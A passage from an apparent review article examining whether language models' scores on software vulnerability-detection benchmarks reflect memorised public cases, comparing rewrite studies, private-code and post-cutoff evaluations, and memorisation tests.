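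The average fell by 26.7 points with the plain prompt and by 14.5 when the prompt named the CWE class. With the plain prompt, Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 38 to 12 after the rewrite, and its false alarms rose from 22 to 41. With the class named, its correct diagnoses fell from 48 to 38, and it raised only five false alarms. Gemini could evidently follow most of the rewritten programs when told what to look for. Without that hint, it may have reported the inserted code instead of the real flaw.

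Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose score rose after the rewrite, and only when the prompt named the vulnerability class. Lu and colleagues found that it recognised the inserted changes, and suggest that its training had prepared it for them. A simpler explanation seems to be that it flagged almost every rewritten program. Its correct diagnoses rose from 26 to 41, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, and each set has only about 50 safe programs.

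The comparison has two weaknesses. The published rates imply 50 vulnerable programs before the rewrite and 52 after it, so the sets don't match exactly, but a difference of two programs can't explain drops of this size. The paper also leaves unclear whether revealing comments and names had already been removed from the "original" programs. If they had not, some of the drop comes from removing those hints.

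The newest agents seem to depend much less on names. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (November 2026), Tian, Yu and colleagues tested them on 40 real JavaScript applications averaging about 37,000 lines. Each contained a known vulnerability that was first disclosed after every tested model had been released. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.1-sol, found the vulnerability in 25 applications (62.5%) with the original code and in 22 (55%) after the researchers changed the names. Having another language model rewrite the code without special rules made no difference.

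Rewrites designed to mislead an agent had a much larger effect. Tian and colleagues, who want to help developers hide undiscovered flaws from attackers, tested many candidate rewrites on a detection agent and kept the ones that worked. Codex's detection rate fell to 30%, and warning it that someone might have altered the code raised the rate only to 37.5%. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, went from finding all 40 vulnerabilities to finding 45% of them. Because of how the rewrites were selected, these results are close to a worst case. They show that someone can mislead these agents on purpose, but not that ordinary differences in style would.

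Results elsewhere are mixed. Kaniewski and colleagues cite six studies in which renaming, reordering or reformatting made detectors perform worse. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), four rewrites of conditions and loops lowered the scores of several models, but UniXcoder's fell by only 0.1% on average. This stability is hard to interpret because a detector could also score consistently by flagging nearly everything, as the UniXcoder detector trained on Big-Vul did on BenchVul.

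A model's score can also change without a loss of ability. Rewriting PrimeVul lowered the precision of the detector in *LLMxCPG* (2025) but raised its detection rate, which may only mean that it answered "vulnerable" more often. *SoK* (2025) found little correlation between models' accuracy on unaltered code and their robustness to superficial changes.

### Surface patterns learned in fine-tuning

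Fine-tuning can teach a model surface patterns if they are enough to tell the vulnerable training examples from the rest. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* calls this the "Semantic Trap", in which a model learns what vulnerable code tends to look like but not what makes it vulnerable.

The study built two datasets from the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One adds repaired versions of those functions, and the other adds an equal number of unrelated safe functions. The researchers fine-tuned five open models, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset. One version of each model learned to give only a verdict. Another learned to write out its reasoning first, from explanations by a stronger model that had seen the correct answer, the CWE class and the developer's commit message. The researchers then tested every version on both kinds of safe code. The results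 for Qwen3-8B are typical:

| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | | | | |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 97.5% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 72.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Repaired | Unrelated | 77.1% | 74.9% | 65.9% |
| **With written reasoning** | | | | |
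| Unrelated | Unrelated | 61.2% | 26.7% | 67.4% |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 63.4% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 49.3% | 43.0% | 54.3% |
| Repaired | Unrelated | 50.3% | 48.2% | 53.8% |

A model trained on unrelated safe code appears to work well until it is tested on repaired code. All five verdict-only models trained this way flagged 94–95% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. Their F1 scores on that test were about 72–73%, but a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score as well, because more than half of the test functions are vulnerable.

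Training on repaired code helped the models distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version, although it lowered F1. The verdict-only models trained on repairs flagged vulnerable code 5 to 11 percentage points more often than repaired code, compared with 2 to 3 points for those trained on unrelated code. The separation is still weak, which matches CWE-Trace, where fine-tuning shifted the models' biases without making them more accurate.

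Memorisation, as well as surface patterns, may explain the 94% figure. The two datasets share their vulnerable functions, so a model should flag about the same proportion of them in both tests. The verdict-only Qwen3-8B flagged 84% in one and 97% in the other, and the other four models show similar gaps. This is probably because the researchers split each dataset into training and test parts separately, which left many of the second test's vulnerable functions in the training data. The model would then have memorised those functions as vulnerable and flagged the repaired versions because they are nearly identical. The model misses the repair under either explanation, but memorising particular functions is a different problem from relying on surface patterns in general.

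For models trained on unrelated code, written reasoning cut false alarms on repaired code from 94–95% to between 40% and 65%, but it also cut detection rates from about 97% to between 46% and 69%. The gap between the two rates grew only slightly, to between 3 and 6 points, so most of the drop in false alarms came from flagging less code. For models trained on repairs, reasoning narrowed the gap in four of five cases and left it about the same in the fifth.

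The study also applied SecLLMHolmes's seven trivial rewrites to the test functions. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the verdict-only models. For most of the models trained with reasoning, it fell by no more than about 1.1 points, and it sometimes rose slightly. However, nearly all the models trained with reasoning started from a lower F1, and a score close to guessing has little room to fall. The researchers raise this problem for another of their tests, in which verdict-only models did slightly better when the repair had changed more of the code.

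Models' verdicts can follow surface patterns even without fine-tuning. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), models' verdicts on PrimeVul correlated with simple measurements of the code. For example, functions with more parameters were less likely to be judged vulnerable. This correlation doesn't prove that the models used the number of parameters, but there is no obvious reason why analysing the flaw itself would produce it.

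### Broken rewrites and unnatural code

A model may score lower after a rewrite because the rewrite broke the program, not because the model relied on memory or surface patterns. Hort and colleagues implemented 39 published rewrites meant to preserve behaviour, read up to 20 altered functions for each, and found that 23 of the rewrites changed what the code did. Tian and colleagues tested a widely used obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read, and found that it caused 11.5% of the projects' own tests to fail.

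Evaluators can largely rule out accidental changes in behaviour by checking each altered program. Lu and colleagues compiled every program and had two people confirm that it behaved as before. Five of the 100 failed at first and had to be corrected. Tian and colleagues ran 10,062 project tests on the code from their own system, and all of them passed. They also confirmed that a working attack still succeeded on each application.

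The harder objection is that a correct rewrite can still produce code that no developer would write. Names carry information about a program's purpose, and random or false names remove it for any reader. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names confuse people as well as models, and that models trained for reasoning cope better. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes explained correctly what a piece of code did while using the false name for it, so a wrong name in an answer doesn't always mean the analysis is wrong.

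Evaluators can make the rewritten code look less strange by choosing changes that a developer might make, such as replacing a name with a synonym or a `for` loop with a `while` loop. They can also apply one rewrite at a time to see whether only the odd-looking ones hurt detection.

To tell whether scores fall because rewritten code looks unfamiliar or because the model no longer recognises a memorised case, evaluators need to apply the same rewrites to code that the model cannot have memorised. If scores fall equally on old and new vulnerabilities, the rewrite itself is the likelier cause, and only an extra drop on the old ones points to memory. A drop alone does not show memorisation, because detection also fell in two studies that did not use previously published cases. Ullah and colleagues wrote their original programs themselves, and Tian and colleagues used vulnerabilities disclosed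 after the models' release.

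## Comparisons with private code and with later vulnerabilities

To measure how much memorisation raises a model's score, evaluators need vulnerabilities whose reports and fixes were not in its training data. One source is a company's private code, where the vulnerable code, the fix and the bug report all stay inside the company. The other is public code with vulnerabilities disclosed only after the model's training cutoff.

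A good score on private code or later vulnerabilities cannot come from remembering a published answer. It is harder to measure how much memory raises scores on older public cases, because this means comparing two sets of cases that usually differ in more than whether the model has seen them.

### Public Java projects and Teamscale

Dozono and colleagues directly compared public and private code in a paper presented at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025. Their public cases came from CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark with one vulnerability from each of 120 open-source projects. They used 100 of these and dropped the rest because of technical problems, such as files too long for the models. The 35 private cases came from Teamscale, a commercial code-quality monitoring tool with over 1.7 million lines of code. Two of the researchers work for its maker, CQSE. Security experts had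 confirmed each private vulnerability, and CQSE's engineers had fixed it.

Five models received the zero-shot prompt from the ZipUtil example, with extra formatting instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model could report any number of vulnerabilities, each as a list of methods to fix. A case counted as found if any reported vulnerability included a method that the developers had changed. Each reported vulnerability with no such method counted as a false alarm.

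If a model reported three flaws in the ZipUtil case and only one included `process`, it would get one hit and two false alarms. Models did not have to name the type or cause of the flaw, so they could score a hit with the wrong reasoning. Every case contained a known vulnerability, so the test did not measure how often the models flag repaired code.

| | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, private | Precision, public | Precision, private | F1, public | F1, private |
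|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 57% | 67% | 45% | 71% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 46% | 62% | 36% | 65% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 40% | 46% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 57% | 39% | 26% | 51% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 26% | 65% | 43% | 51% | 32% |
| Average | 67% | 45% | 56% | 34% | 59% | 37% |

On the private cases, average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and F1 fell by just over 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini. The detection rate fell significantly for GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5, and F1 fell significantly for o3-mini and both Claude models. All five models did worse on every measure, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results, because all five were tested on the same 35 private cases. If those cases happen to be hard, they are probably hard for every model.

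The models picked the wrong methods more often in private code, but they reported about as many flaws there as in public code, so they had not simply become more cautious. Dividing a model's detection rate by its precision gives the average number of flaws it reported per case, counting both hits and false alarms. For GPT-4o, this average was about 1.1 on public code and 1.3 on private code, and it changed by less than a fifth for every model.

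### Access control and injection

Teamscale's internal tickets have no CWE classes, so Dozono and colleagues sorted all the cases into two broad groups. "Injection" covers flaws in which an attacker's input runs as a command or as code, and "access control" covers flaws that let someone reach what they should not. The F1 scores were:

| | Access control, public (46 cases) | Access control, private (25) | Injection, public (54) | Injection, private (10) |
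|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 69% | 39% | 62% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 28% | 57% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 37% | 46% | 15% |
| Average | 63% | 36% | 55% | 39% |

The average fell by 27 points for access control and 16 for injection. On injection, GPT-4o did slightly better on private code, but with ten private cases, each detection changes the rate by ten points.

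The larger drop for access control may have little to do with memorisation. All 46 public cases in that group are path traversal, where the evidence is often a file name, a path and a missing check in the same method. The private cases may include different flaws, such as a missing check on whether a user has permission to see a report. To find such a flaw, a model has to know who should have permission, which the code may not make clear. The two vulnerability groups had similar scores on private code, so the drop is larger for access control mainly because the models did well on public path traversal.

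The private set also contains a larger share of access control cases than the public set (71% against 46%), but this can't explain the overall drop. On public code, all five models found a larger share of the access control cases than of the injection cases, so the different mix should have raised their scores on the private set.

### Other explanations for the drop

Private vulnerabilities may be harder to find for reasons unrelated to training data. Teamscale's developers review each other's code and use static analysis tools, which may remove the easy flaws before anyone opens a ticket. All 35 cases come from one system with a fairly uniform coding style, so any trait of that system that makes flaws harder to detect affects the whole private set, whereas an unusual project in the public set affects one case in a hundred. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier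 and call their work a case study.

The size of the files and repairs could matter too. A model that names one method at random has a one in five chance of a hit if the repair changed two of the file's ten methods, but only a one in 40 chance if it changed one of 40. Dozono and colleagues do not report the number of methods per file or per repair for either set, so part of the gap could arise because random guesses are more likely to be right on the public cases.

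Some of the false alarms may have been correct. A developer can often fix a flaw either in the method that contains it or in the method that calls it, and an answer that names the one the developer left unchanged is scored as both a miss and a false alarm. A model may also report a real flaw that nobody has noticed. Both problems also affect the public cases, so they explain the drop only if they are more common in Teamscale. That is possible, since outside researchers can't search Teamscale's code for flaws, but there is no evidence either way. Unnoticed flaws could lower precision but not the detection rate, which fell by 22 points.

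Training on the public projects may also help the models even if they haven't memorised the vulnerabilities. The prompt contained only the files that the repair changed, and those files call helper methods defined elsewhere. A model trained on the whole project may have learned what those methods do, but it has to guess what Teamscale's helper methods do.

Whether memorisation or unusually hard cases caused the difference, the public benchmark would have led CQSE to overestimate how well these models would do on Teamscale. The cause matters more for predicting results at other companies, because memorisation would inflate public scores for all of them, while unusually hard cases could be specific to CQSE.

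### Newer models on Airbnb's code

All five models are now old, and no published study seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones. The closest study, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), used only private code. It tested three newer models as agents on confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb, where both authors work. The cases came from outside researchers' bug reports, hired security testers and the company's own engineers.

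In one task, the agent reviewed the pull request (a proposed code change) that had introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the code as it stood just before the repair, starting from a list of files. It could open other files in both tasks. GPT-5.5 then read the agent's findings and the internal ticket, and counted the case as found if acting on the findings would have largely removed the vulnerability. The detection rates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

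| | Reviewing the pull request (40 cases) | Searching existing code (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

Two of the three models found most of the vulnerabilities in existing code, so high detection rates are possible even when the answers haven't been published. But the conditions were favourable. The prompt for this task included worked examples of vulnerabilities common at Airbnb, so it was not zero-shot. A language model with access to the tickets had also screened the cases, keeping only those where it could confirm that the flaw was present before the repair and absent afterwards. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

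These figures can't show whether the same models would have done better on public code, because there is no matching set of public cases. Both tasks drew on the same pool of Airbnb vulnerabilities, yet Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 39 percentage points higher in one than in the other. A difference in set-up can evidently produce a larger gap than the one between Teamscale and the public projects. When reviewing pull requests, the agents were told to report only newly introduced flaws and to leave out doubtful ones, and Opus 4.7 reported nothing on 12 of the 40 without opening any files.

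Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri chose not to measure precision, because a finding that matches no ticket may still be real. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 missed the leak of private messages described in the ticket but reported eight other problems, covering missing permission checks in five related parts of the same service. Under Dozono and colleagues' rules, findings like these would count as false alarms unless they included a repaired method.

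Private code also uses public libraries, so it is not entirely new to a model. Three of the Airbnb cases involved SnakeYAML, a Java library with an unsafe default setting that has had a CVE record since 2022. A model could recognise this flaw from the public record. Sonnet 4.6 reliably reported the flaw and may have recognised it this way, while GPT-5.5 opened the right file all three times but reported nothing.

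### Earlier and later records in the same benchmark

Dozono and colleagues also split their public cases by the year of the CVE record. This avoids comparing many open-source projects with one commercial system, and the scores fell again. The published rates imply these numbers of vulnerabilities found:

| | Training cutoff | Found, before 2023 (81 cases) | Found, from 2023 (19 cases) | F1, before 2023 | F1, from 2023 |
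|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 65 (80%) | 11 (58%) | 74% | 56% |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 59 (73%) | 9 (47%) | 70% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 34 (42%) | 8 (42%) | 52% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 63 (78%) | 12 (63%) | 59% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 61 (75%) | 13 (68%) | 52% | 46% |

The detection rate dropped significantly only for GPT-4o and o3-mini, and F1 only for o3-mini. These three results came from 15 tests, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. There are only 19 later cases, so each one changes the detection rate by about five percentage points. Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

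The dates pose a more basic problem, because the split falls in January 2023, before the training cutoff of every model in the study. All but one of the 19 later records date from 2023, so the training data for both Claude models could include material about at least 18 of them. The data for GPT-4o and o3-mini could include material about those published before October 2023. The later group therefore cannot be treated as unseen, and the comparison is between records that had been public for longer and shorter periods. That difference could still affect memorisation, since articles about older vulnerabilities, and copies of them, have had more time to accumulate.

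### Problems with training cutoffs

A split at each model's actual cutoff is better, but the model may still have trained on the vulnerable code, which can be public for years before anyone reports the flaw. While testing agents on *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark built from flaws that automated fuzzing found in open-source projects, researchers came across nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

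Choosing a recent version of the program does not rule out memorisation. Li and colleagues warn in their study of project-scale tools that new versions can retain old code, and that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that later material stayed out of training. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an agent on five projects where the vulnerable version and the repair were both 10 to 12 months newer than the model's known cutoff. The agent reached an F1 score of 95.5%, but the vulnerable version was a snapshot from around the time of the repair, and its faulty lines could be much older. The task was also easier than open-ended detection, because the agent only had to judge whether warnings from CodeQL were real.

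Developers do not always publish exact training cutoffs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses flaws in four web plugins, disclosed in September and October 2025. Its researchers could only assume that the models' cutoffs fell in the first half of that year. They argue that leakage is unlikely because no model found the Responsive Lightbox plugin's flaw, which was already public on 15 September. This is weak evidence about the other three flaws, since a model can memorise one report and not another.

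New models also have few suitable test cases, because little time has passed since their cutoffs. *Code-Augur* (2026), which presents a vulnerability detection agent, built its benchmark from bugs reported after the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The database it used did not yet contain any reproducible vulnerabilities that were fully after DeepSeek V4's cutoff.

Running several models on the same cases can make a small test set look larger than it is. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), 16 combinations of agent, model and task fell after the relevant cutoff, but they involved only three CVE records. The researchers therefore decided against a pooled before-and-after comparison, which would have counted the same three vulnerabilities repeatedly and mixed the effect of their age with that of their difficulty.

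Older and newer cases can differ greatly in difficulty, and the newer ones can be easier. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The older set had 120 vulnerabilities from public audit contests, most of them held before August 2025. The newer set had 22 real attacks that all happened after every tested model was released. The best agent on the older set detected 47.5% of the vulnerabilities, and the best on the newer set detected 65%.

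Memory can't explain a higher score on cases that no model could have read about. The newer vulnerabilities were probably easier to find, since each had been obvious enough for an attacker to exploit, and all or nearly all the agents detected six of the 22. But if easier cases can raise the best score by 17 points, they could also hide an advantage from memory of about that size. Harder cases could likewise lower the score and make it look as if memory had helped on the older ones.

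CyberGym has the largest before-and-after comparison of these studies. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities, and for each of four models, at least 88 of them came after the model's cutoff. None of the four did significantly worse on the later cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the cases from before its cutoff and 12.5% of those from after it. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded on 7.7% of the earlier cases and 8.0% of the later ones.

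This is limited evidence about detection for two reasons. First, the agent is given a description of the vulnerability and has to produce an input that crashes the program, so remembering the public report would give it little new information. Second, the success rates are low. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% on earlier cases to 5.6% on the 142 later ones, with a margin of error of about four points on the difference, so the true drop could be anywhere from almost zero to more than eight points.

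A harder version of the test is closer to detection because the agent gets only the code. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of all the vulnerabilities and on the same share of the later ones (5 of 142). The matching rates weakly suggest that it did not depend on memory, but five successes are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

The study by Tian and colleagues is the best evidence that current models can detect vulnerabilities without memorised reports. In it, Claude Code found all 40 vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' release. The study did not compare these with older cases, so it does not show how much memorised reports would have helped weaker agents.

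### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

Evaluators can separate the effect of memorisation from that of case difficulty by running two models on the same cases. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes this method for forecasting questions, where a model's training data may already include the outcome. The method also applies directly to vulnerabilities.

Suppose model A's training ended in December 2025 and model B's in December 2024. Both search for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and in 2026. Only model A could have read about the 2025 cases, and neither could have read about the 2026 ones. With invented detection rates, the results might be:

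| | 2025 cases | 2026 cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Model B | 45% | 37% | 8 points |

Model B had no reports to remember in either year, so its drop of 8 points suggests that the 2026 cases are harder. If they are equally harder for model A, the remaining 12 points of its drop come from memory:

$$\text{memory} = (A_{2025} - A_{2026}) - (B_{2025} - B_{2026}) = 20 - 8 = 12 \text{ points}$$

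Even if model A is the better model, the result is not affected as long as its advantage is the same in both years. But the method depends on harder cases lowering both scores by the same amount. If model B found only 5% of the 2025 cases, its score could not fall by more than 5 points however hard the 2026 cases were, and most of the effect of difficulty on model A would look like memorisation.

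Comparing models with different training cutoffs can confuse contamination with ability, because the models with the earliest cutoffs are usually also the weakest. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 69 models with different cutoffs on a set of mathematics questions to measure contamination. The few models that could not have seen the questions were all old and weak. The estimated effect of contamination was positive under one averaging method and negative under another. It became stable only when the researchers switched to a benchmark where the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

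Evaluators can partly check the assumption on cases that are new to both models. If model A's lead over model B stays constant from month to month during 2026, it is more plausible that the lead would also have been constant in 2025 without memory. They can't check this directly for 2025, because memory may have affected model A's score on cases from that year.

The test also needs many cases. With $n$ cases per year and detection rates near 50%, each of the four rates has a variance of about $0.25/n$. If the models' successes are unrelated, the standard error of the estimate is

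$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A common rule is that a study can reliably detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors. To detect a 12-point effect, it would need $n = (2.8/0.12)^2$, or about 540 cases per year. Two models usually succeed on many of the same cases, which lowers the number needed, but it would probably still be in the hundreds.

Dozono and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test, although the comparison model, Claude 3.7, could have read about nearly all the cases instead of none. GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023, and its detection rate fell by 22 points on the later records. Claude 3.7's training ended a year later, and its rate fell by 7 points. One would expect this 15-point difference if GPT-4o had not seen the reports from late 2023. But the difference would disappear if GPT-4o had found three more of the 19 vulnerabilities,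 and Gemini's detection rate did not fall, even though its cutoff is only a month later than GPT-4o's.

### Why CWE-Trace found no effect

CWE-Trace found no advantage from contamination. This is compatible with the drop on Teamscale, because the two studies looked at different kinds of exposure in very different models.

CWE-Trace directly tested for overlap only with the fine-tuning data, where a CVE number covers about 51 functions labelled safe for each one that contains the flaw. A model can learn little from such data about which function was at fault, but an article in its pretraining data could name the function and explain the mistake. Zibaeirad and Vieira themselves write that contamination can still matter and that a shared CVE number is too crude a measure of what a model has memorised.

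Their comparison by date does cover pretraining, but high scores left little room for memory to have a visible effect. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 97% of the older vulnerable samples, so recognising some of them could have raised its detection rate by three points at most. GPT-4.1-mini flagged only about 7%, which left plenty of room for a higher score if it had remembered the reports on many of those kernel vulnerabilities. Its result is therefore evidence that this small model gained little from memory.

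CWE-Trace's averaged scores could also hide an effect of memorisation. A model that has memorised a function as vulnerable may also flag the nearly identical patched version, which leaves its average accuracy unchanged. The eight models' results differed slightly in the direction this would predict. They flagged 46% of the older vulnerable samples and 43% of those from 2025, and they cleared 42% of the older patched samples and 47% of those from 2025. However, the 2025 samples were also much shorter, with about 61 lines of vulnerable code on average compared with 109, and models tend to flag longer code more often, so length may explain the whole difference.

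Other findings of little or no contamination have similar limits. The eight models that gained little from memorisation on CVEFixes were open code models, not the large commercial systems that Dozono and colleagues tested. *Chasing Shadows* found no trace of PrimeVul in one public web collection, but a model can learn about a vulnerability from the project's history even if the benchmark is not in its training data.

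At least two explanations fit all these results. Memory may help large models on well-documented public cases but add little for small models or for tasks where success is rare, which would produce a drop on Teamscale and none in CWE-Trace or CyberGym. Alternatively, memory may hardly matter anywhere, and Teamscale's vulnerabilities may be harder to find.

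## Tests of whether a model has memorised a benchmark

Evaluators can infer memorisation when a model scores worse on private code or later vulnerabilities, but the gap may have other causes. They can also test directly whether the model remembers particular cases, by asking it for text it could not guess, measuring the probability it assigns to the text of a test case, or altering the case and checking whether the model still gets it right.

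### Three tests on one case

For the Zip Slip flaw in ZipUtil, the tests would work as follows:

| Test | Access needed | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to continue the file, or to name the CVE record from the code | The model's written answers | It names CVE-2018-1002201, so it has almost certainly read about this case | It didn't produce the text for this prompt, but may still associate the class name with a flaw |
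| Measure how probable the model finds the file | The probability of each token, which usually requires an open model | The file is much more probable than similar unseen code, so the model has probably read it, though perhaps not the report of the flaw | Weak evidence, because many files from the training data don't stand out either |
| Compare answers on the original and an altered version | Written answers, and an altered version that is equally difficult | It names `process` only in the original, so it relied on something that the alteration removed | It didn't need the altered details, but may still have read the report |

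A CVE identifier makes a good test because nobody can work out the number from the code. A model's continuation of code is harder to interpret, because a good model given the first half of a method that unpacks an archive may write a similar second half without having seen the file. The tester should look for details the model could not guess, such as ZipUtil's error message about "multiple roots".

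### Asking for the text

*Reveree* (2026) applies this test to capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player recovers a hidden string called the flag. The models received only a challenge's description, not the program that contained the flag. For picoCTF, a public collection of challenges, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the flags exactly. This figure may rest on very few cases, since two flags out of 27 would give the same percentage, but even one exact match is hard to explain without memorisation.

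The study also counted partial matches, where an answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 both scored 25.9% on this measure, though GPT-5 had no exact matches. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memorisation because flags often contain words related to the challenge, so a model might guess four characters from the description. On a second collection, NYU-CTF, no model reproduced a whole flag and at most 3.3% of answers matched partially. Models evidently remember some public collections much better than others, even when the task is the same kind.

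*Chasing Shadows* reports the main test of this kind for vulnerability detection. It gave seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, along with the project's name and the commit's identifier, and asked them to write the rest. None completed a single message or function, even when an answer needed to share only 75% of its words with the original.

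Models trained to be helpful assistants sometimes stop reproducing training text they have memorised. To check for this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 complete commit messages, a method that had made models reproduce memorised text in earlier work, but GPT-3.5 still reproduced none.

The researchers call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, but that seems overstated. Zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. More importantly, the test detects only text that a model can reproduce nearly word for word, and a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it. PrimeVul's functions come from some of the best-known C and C++ projects on GitHub, so code models have very likely trained on some of them. The supporting search of Common Crawl covered the snapshots listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, but all seven models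 are newer.

A model can also remember what code does without remembering its wording. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which StarCoder, an open code model, had to continue a function that turns a password into an encryption key. Its version gave the same output as the training code on every input tested, while a comparison model returned the password unchanged. A test that looks for matching text would have missed this memorisation, because StarCoder's version scored only 0.23 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

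Evaluators sometimes find evidence of memorisation without asking the model for it. *RustMizan* examined a small sample of agents' written reasoning and found a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro named a CVE identifier and specific line numbers from memory, although the prompt didn't mention the public report. This is good evidence about that one case, but it doesn't show how often the model relied on memory without writing it down.

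### How probable the model finds the text

A test that uses probabilities does not depend on the model's willingness or ability to recite. Training makes the next token of each training document more probable, so a model should be less "surprised" by a file it has trained on than by a similar new one. The simplest measure is the average surprise over the file's $T$ tokens, called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

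A low loss may also mean that the file is easy to predict. A Java file full of standard imports has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. One refinement, Min-K%, scores only the least probable tokens in the file, on the theory that an unusual name or number is hard to predict unless the model was trained on it. Another, PAC, compares the file with slightly altered copies. If the original is much more probable than its copies, ordinary predictability is less likely to explain the low loss.

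Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, describe a competition to build such tests for source code. They chose models with public training data, so they knew which files each model had trained on. The unseen files came from a collection from which its builders had removed exact and near copies of that data. The AUROC scores, where guessing gives 0.5, were:

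| | StarCoder2-3B | Mellum (not available to entrants) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.594 | 0.568–0.613 |
| Min-K% | 0.597 | 0.568–0.613 |
| PAC | 0.563 | 0.568–0.613 |
| SERSEM, the winning entry | 0.773 | 0.753 |

For Mellum, the range covers the three standard methods and the other entry. The standard methods were only slightly better than guessing on files the models had definitely trained on, so a negative result from one of them is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a file. SERSEM did better by giving more weight to comments, long names and other text that reflects a developer's personal choices, and by using the model's activations as well as its probabilities.

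Even SERSEM's result may be too favourable. To stop entrants from telling the two groups apart by vocabulary, the organisers trained a simple classifier on word counts and kept only the files it misclassified. This reverses the difference in vocabulary instead of removing it. A method that learns from labelled files could pick up the reversed pattern, which would have nothing to do with memory. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly criticises tests that report high scores on files a classifier could sort without using the model. It finds that probability tests perform near chance when the comparison is fair. One published activation probe scored 54.0 and 51.9 out of 100 when the test items had appeared once or twice in training.

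An evaluator also has to choose a threshold for treating a file as seen in training. Katzy and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wants to be almost certain that a file was in training can keep only a small fraction of the files the test flags. Removing every seen file from a benchmark, however, means losing many unseen ones. A test with an AUROC of 0.77 can help estimate whether a large collection was in the training data, but it isn't useful for deciding whether ZipUtil alone was.

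*Excess Separability* suggests that benchmark builders could make later checks much easier by holding back a random part of the test set when they publish the rest. The two parts would differ only by chance, so if a model trained after publication did clearly better on the published part, it probably saw that part in training. This would work only partly for vulnerabilities, because builders can hold back their labels and their choice of cases, but the CVE records, fixes and code are already public.

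### Comparing original and altered items

Evaluators can test for memorisation without access to the model's probabilities by altering the test cases. Researchers use similar changes to test whether a model understands code, but here they look for a drop in performance that only memorisation would explain.

*RustMizan* contains 42 vulnerabilities in Rust packages, all with CVE records, in 173 versions of different sizes. Its software can rename variables, change the formatting and replace `for` loops with `while` loops, while keeping track of which lines contain the flaw. Four models worked as agents on the original and altered code. Their F1 scores for identifying the vulnerable lines were:

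| | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% | 19.7% | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 16.4% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 20.7% | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2% | 25.2% | +5.0 |
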